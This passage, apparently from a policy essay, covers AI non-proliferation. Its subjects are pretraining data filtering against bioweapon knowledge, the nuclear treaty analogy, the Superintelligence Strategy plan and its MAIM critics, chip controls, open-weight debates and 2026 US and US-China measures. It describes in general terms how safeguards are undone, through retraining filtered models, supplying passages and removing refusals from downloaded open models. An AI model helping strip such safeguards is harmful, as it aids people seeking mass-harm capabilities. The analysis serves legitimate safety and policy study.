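The researchers measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using harmless questions on subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons. Many were easy to guess (always picking the longest answer scored 46%), so the researchers discarded those that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder format, in which a model does not see the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

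Then the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protections added after ordinary training. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid those other protections but made no difference to the filtered models.

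Ten thousand steps is not a great obstacle in itself, because, as the researchers point out, anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good training material to be harder. The harmless test collection they used cost its makers more than $200,000, and a dangerous one would require rarer expertise. An ordinary criminal would probably fail to build one, but a state might succeed.

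Filtered models also answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A second defence, which disrupts a model's handling of dangerous subjects, blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages. The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That is a fair point about a single fact, but less so about a project in which the model would combine many facts.

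The experiment used models that were small by commercial standards, with 6.9 billion weights. They had not been trained as chatbots and answered short test questions, so the results may not carry over to a large model that can reason through a problem. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss gives some reason for doubt. The company roughly halved several sets of biology data when training the model, yet Wallace and colleagues found it about as good at biology as a comparable model trained without the cut. However, halving the data is much milder than removing it, because a model trained on half the papers on a subject may still learn the subject.

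Filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why it did well on biological threats, while other researchers had mixed results filtering out toxic language, which a model can produce without special information. By the same reasoning, filtering suits the knowledge needed for mass harm, but it would do little about Schmidt's example, "how to kill someone", because too much ordinary writing touches on that.

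Filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing hacking. The UK institute sees attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a useful model, but leaving out programming would remove much of what customers pay for.

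## Does any non-proliferation regime cover AI?

No treaty limited who could build, hold or release a dangerous AI model when Schmidt spoke, and none does as of December 2026. Governments have some parts of a regime, most importantly American controls on chip exports. These measures affect data centres and closed models, but they do little to restrict an open model that people have already downloaded.

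### How the nuclear regime works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised not to help others get one and to negotiate towards disarmament. In return, the other members promised never to acquire one, while keeping the right to civilian nuclear power. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb three years later.

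Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material from civilian plants. They compare stocks of uranium and plutonium with the operators' records, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. Exporting countries coordinate their sales rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they set up after India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

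This can work because a bomb needs material that is scarce, hard to make and possible to detect. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope used in bombs, and concentrating it takes an industrial plant. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of that isotope, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. The basic design of a simple bomb has been largely public for decades, but it is useless without the material. Governments can also remove material, as the United States did in 1994 when it flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan.

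### Where AI differs

Like enriching uranium, training a leading model requires specialised equipment that inspectors could count. It takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them are too large and use too much power to hide easily.

The comparison with nuclear material fails once training ends, because the finished model is a file. A thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would for a missing kilogram of uranium. The model can also be used indefinitely, whereas a bomb consumes its material. Once a model is released, nobody can remove it from circulation the way the United States flew highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994.

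Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. OpenAI designed the larger version of gpt-oss to run on a single data-centre chip. A regime that counted chips might therefore detect a group trying to train a rival to the leading models, but it would miss someone who had downloaded an open model and removed its refusals. Chip counts also become less useful as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing, so a limit that seemed safe one year could allow a dangerous model a few years later.

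### What Schmidt had already proposed

Seven months before the London interview, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set out a plan of deterrence, non-proliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is meant to stop any great power from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Competitiveness includes making chips domestically and adopting AI in the armed forces. Non-proliferation is aimed at "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states).

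The paper compares its plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it describes as uniting powers to keep bomb material from terrorists. That description is loose, because the treaty restrains states, whereas a 2004 UN Security Council resolution required governments to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists. The plan is closer to the resolution, which makes it easier to agree on. China would keep its own AI and would only have to help keep the technology from others.

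The authors' first proposal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, cameras would monitor them between visits, and satellites would look for undeclared sites. A chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points, and its built-in software could shut it down in the wrong country. It could also need regular permission to keep running, or connect only to chips on an approved list. The authors expect these features to reduce smuggling but not to end it.

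They recommend protecting model weights from terrorists and disloyal insiders with ordinary security measures, such as vetting staff and limiting which employees have access. They consider it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies, since trying could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

They also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, because published weights are "irreversibly proliferated". This is the only measure that deals directly with open models, but they give it just two paragraphs and name no body to test models before release and no penalty for breaking the ban. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it.

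The last part of the non-proliferation plan covers safeguards in the models that companies offer to the public. These include refusal training, filters, and identity checks that would let a verified virologist get help denied to an anonymous user. The authors want compulsory government testing, but they prefer legal liability to licensing because good practice changes quickly. They call safeguards inside models "fairly robust" and cite systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. Schmidt stressed in London that attackers do get through. Both can be true, but their optimism applies only while a company runs the model itself.

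### The critics and the reply

Most of the published criticism of *Superintelligence Strategy* was about its proposal for deterrence, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.

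Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear line, since everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, and on near-certain retaliation, while sabotage of software offers neither. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which Schmidt did not co-write, that MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, so it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They suggest drawing the line at the point where AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that vague threats can also deter.

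The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the plan with a 2023 call for an international moratorium backed by airstrikes on rogue data centres. Such enforcement depends on outsiders spotting dangerous progress in time to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja have the most trouble with an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, who argue that a country may as well carry on if it would lose its AI programme either through sabotage or by giving in to the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would still have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions. They may be right, but the plan would then only delay superintelligence.

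*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns of military escalation, especially if projects become so well protected against hacking that only missiles could stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Who is right depends on whether states would attack each other's data centres without MAIM. Agreed rules might make attacks rarer if states would attack anyway, but otherwise a doctrine that justifies attacks could make them more likely.

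The reply is a defense of deterrence only, so it doesn't settle whether the non-proliferation plan would work. It does include a concession that the more stable forms of MAIM need verification and enforcement. The chip inspections in the original paper would be one way to start.

### Schmidt on open models

Schmidt has treated open models both as a danger and as something the West should supply. In a paper with Hendrycks and Wang, he rejects a hands-off policy under which American developers keep publishing their most advanced weights. Yet in September 2025, a month before his London remarks, he warned that most of the world would end up using China's open models, and said he would rather see models built on Western values spread.

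The two views are compatible if openness is acceptable up to a threshold. A company could publish a model that writes good software and withhold one that could help someone make a virus. But the threshold would have to bind Chinese developers too. If only American companies observed it, a Chinese lab could still release a model that dangerous, and it would not reflect Western values.

Those values are also easier to remove from an open model than Schmidt's argument suggests. Developers instil them largely through the same late training as refusals, so anyone with the weights can train them away. His point about influence still holds because most users won't bother, but a non-proliferation regime exists to stop the few who do.

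Much of the American technology industry argued for open models in an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. The letter argues that open models let startups and universities build on advanced AI without paying to train it, let customers keep control of their data, and hold down prices through competition. It also argues that defenders need models of similar ability to the advanced AI attackers will use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

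Publishing models does help research, as O'Brien and colleagues could release theirs for others to attack. EleutherAI, where some of them work, signed the letter. The security argument is good for software, where defenders can fix the flaws they find, but weaker for biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

The letter's signatories admit that developers cannot control released weights and that altered copies are hard to trace, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Because nobody can recall the weights, this means acting after the damage. Many signatories also have a financial interest, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter while opposing a possible American ban on Chinese models. Such a ban would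 do little for non-proliferation because it would not remove copies outside the United States.

### The rules in October 2025

Schmidt was right that no good regime existed, though several laws did some of the work of one.

| Rule | Status when Schmidt spoke | Open models | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applied to new models from August 2025, with fines only from August 2026 | Included, with lighter paperwork for less powerful ones | EU officials can demand documents and test models |
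| US chip export controls | In force since October 2022 | Affected only through the chips needed to train them | US officials license sales and can inspect buyers |
| US rule on exporting weights | Issued in January 2025; the Trump administration dropped it in May | Exempt | None, since it never took effect |
| California's SB 53 | Signed on 29 September 2025, effective from January 2026 | Included above a computing threshold | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents; the state can fine them |

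All four restrict companies but not what a government may build for itself. The American rule on weights came closest to addressing Schmidt's warning. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level at or beyond the largest training runs of the time. But it exempted published weights, so it would have applied only to the models that were already hardest to obtain.

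The EU law covers open models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. If the model is open, the Commission could stop new downloads from the developer's site but couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded.

Chip controls were the strongest measure. The Netherlands and Japan had also restricted sales of chipmaking machines, so a small group of supplier countries was coordinating in practice, somewhat as nuclear exporters do. But the controls were aimed mainly at China, whose cooperation a worldwide regime would need. One AI treaty, a Council of Europe convention, had been open for signature since 2024 but had not taken effect. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than who may hold a dangerous model.

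### American controls in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says the order told the security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a scheme for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. The law and security journal Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute authorizing it.

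On 12 June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign. By the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026).

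This order was the strongest non-proliferation measure any government had taken against a finished model. It worked because the models were closed, so Anthropic could switch them off. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have achieved almost nothing.

The American system is also a poor basis for an international one. The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a policy of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Other countries can't adopt an unpublished standard or check whether American companies meet it, though there may be good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability secret.

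### Talks between states

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that some experts considered such steps important. A hotline doesn't limit weapons by itself, but it doesn't rule out a later treaty either. Washington and Moscow opened their nuclear hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready to sign.

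Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to exchange standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Shared tests would help, since two countries can't agree on a threshold that they measure differently. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a vaguer outcome, with Trump saying that he and President Xi Jinping favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition".

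Bessent gave one specific result, that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. This concerns how states use AI rather than who can obtain it. A rival would also struggle to verify it, since a missile looks the same whether or not a person approved the launch. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that, three days before the leaders met, Washington tightened its chip controls again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. The best Nvidia chip China could buy, with a licence, was the second-tier H200. Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own. If it succeeds, American export rules will have much less effect on who can train a leading model.

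The United Nations has wider membership but weaker powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on governing AI, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel can assess evidence about both open and closed models, but it cannot inspect laboratories or give orders to governments, and its remit excludes military AI.

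### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Unlike most earlier pledges about testing, this would restrict how capable the models themselves could be. But it is a proposal for companies and would not bind a state or a developer that declined to join.

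Verification would be difficult too, because an outsider checking a model against a limit would either need access to it or have to trust the company's figures. A limit on general ability could also miss a smaller model with specialist training in virology.

Even if everyone obeyed a limit on the most capable models, it would not address the proliferation Schmidt warned about, which happens as older abilities reach more people. If the best closed models stopped improving tomorrow, open ones could still catch up with them.
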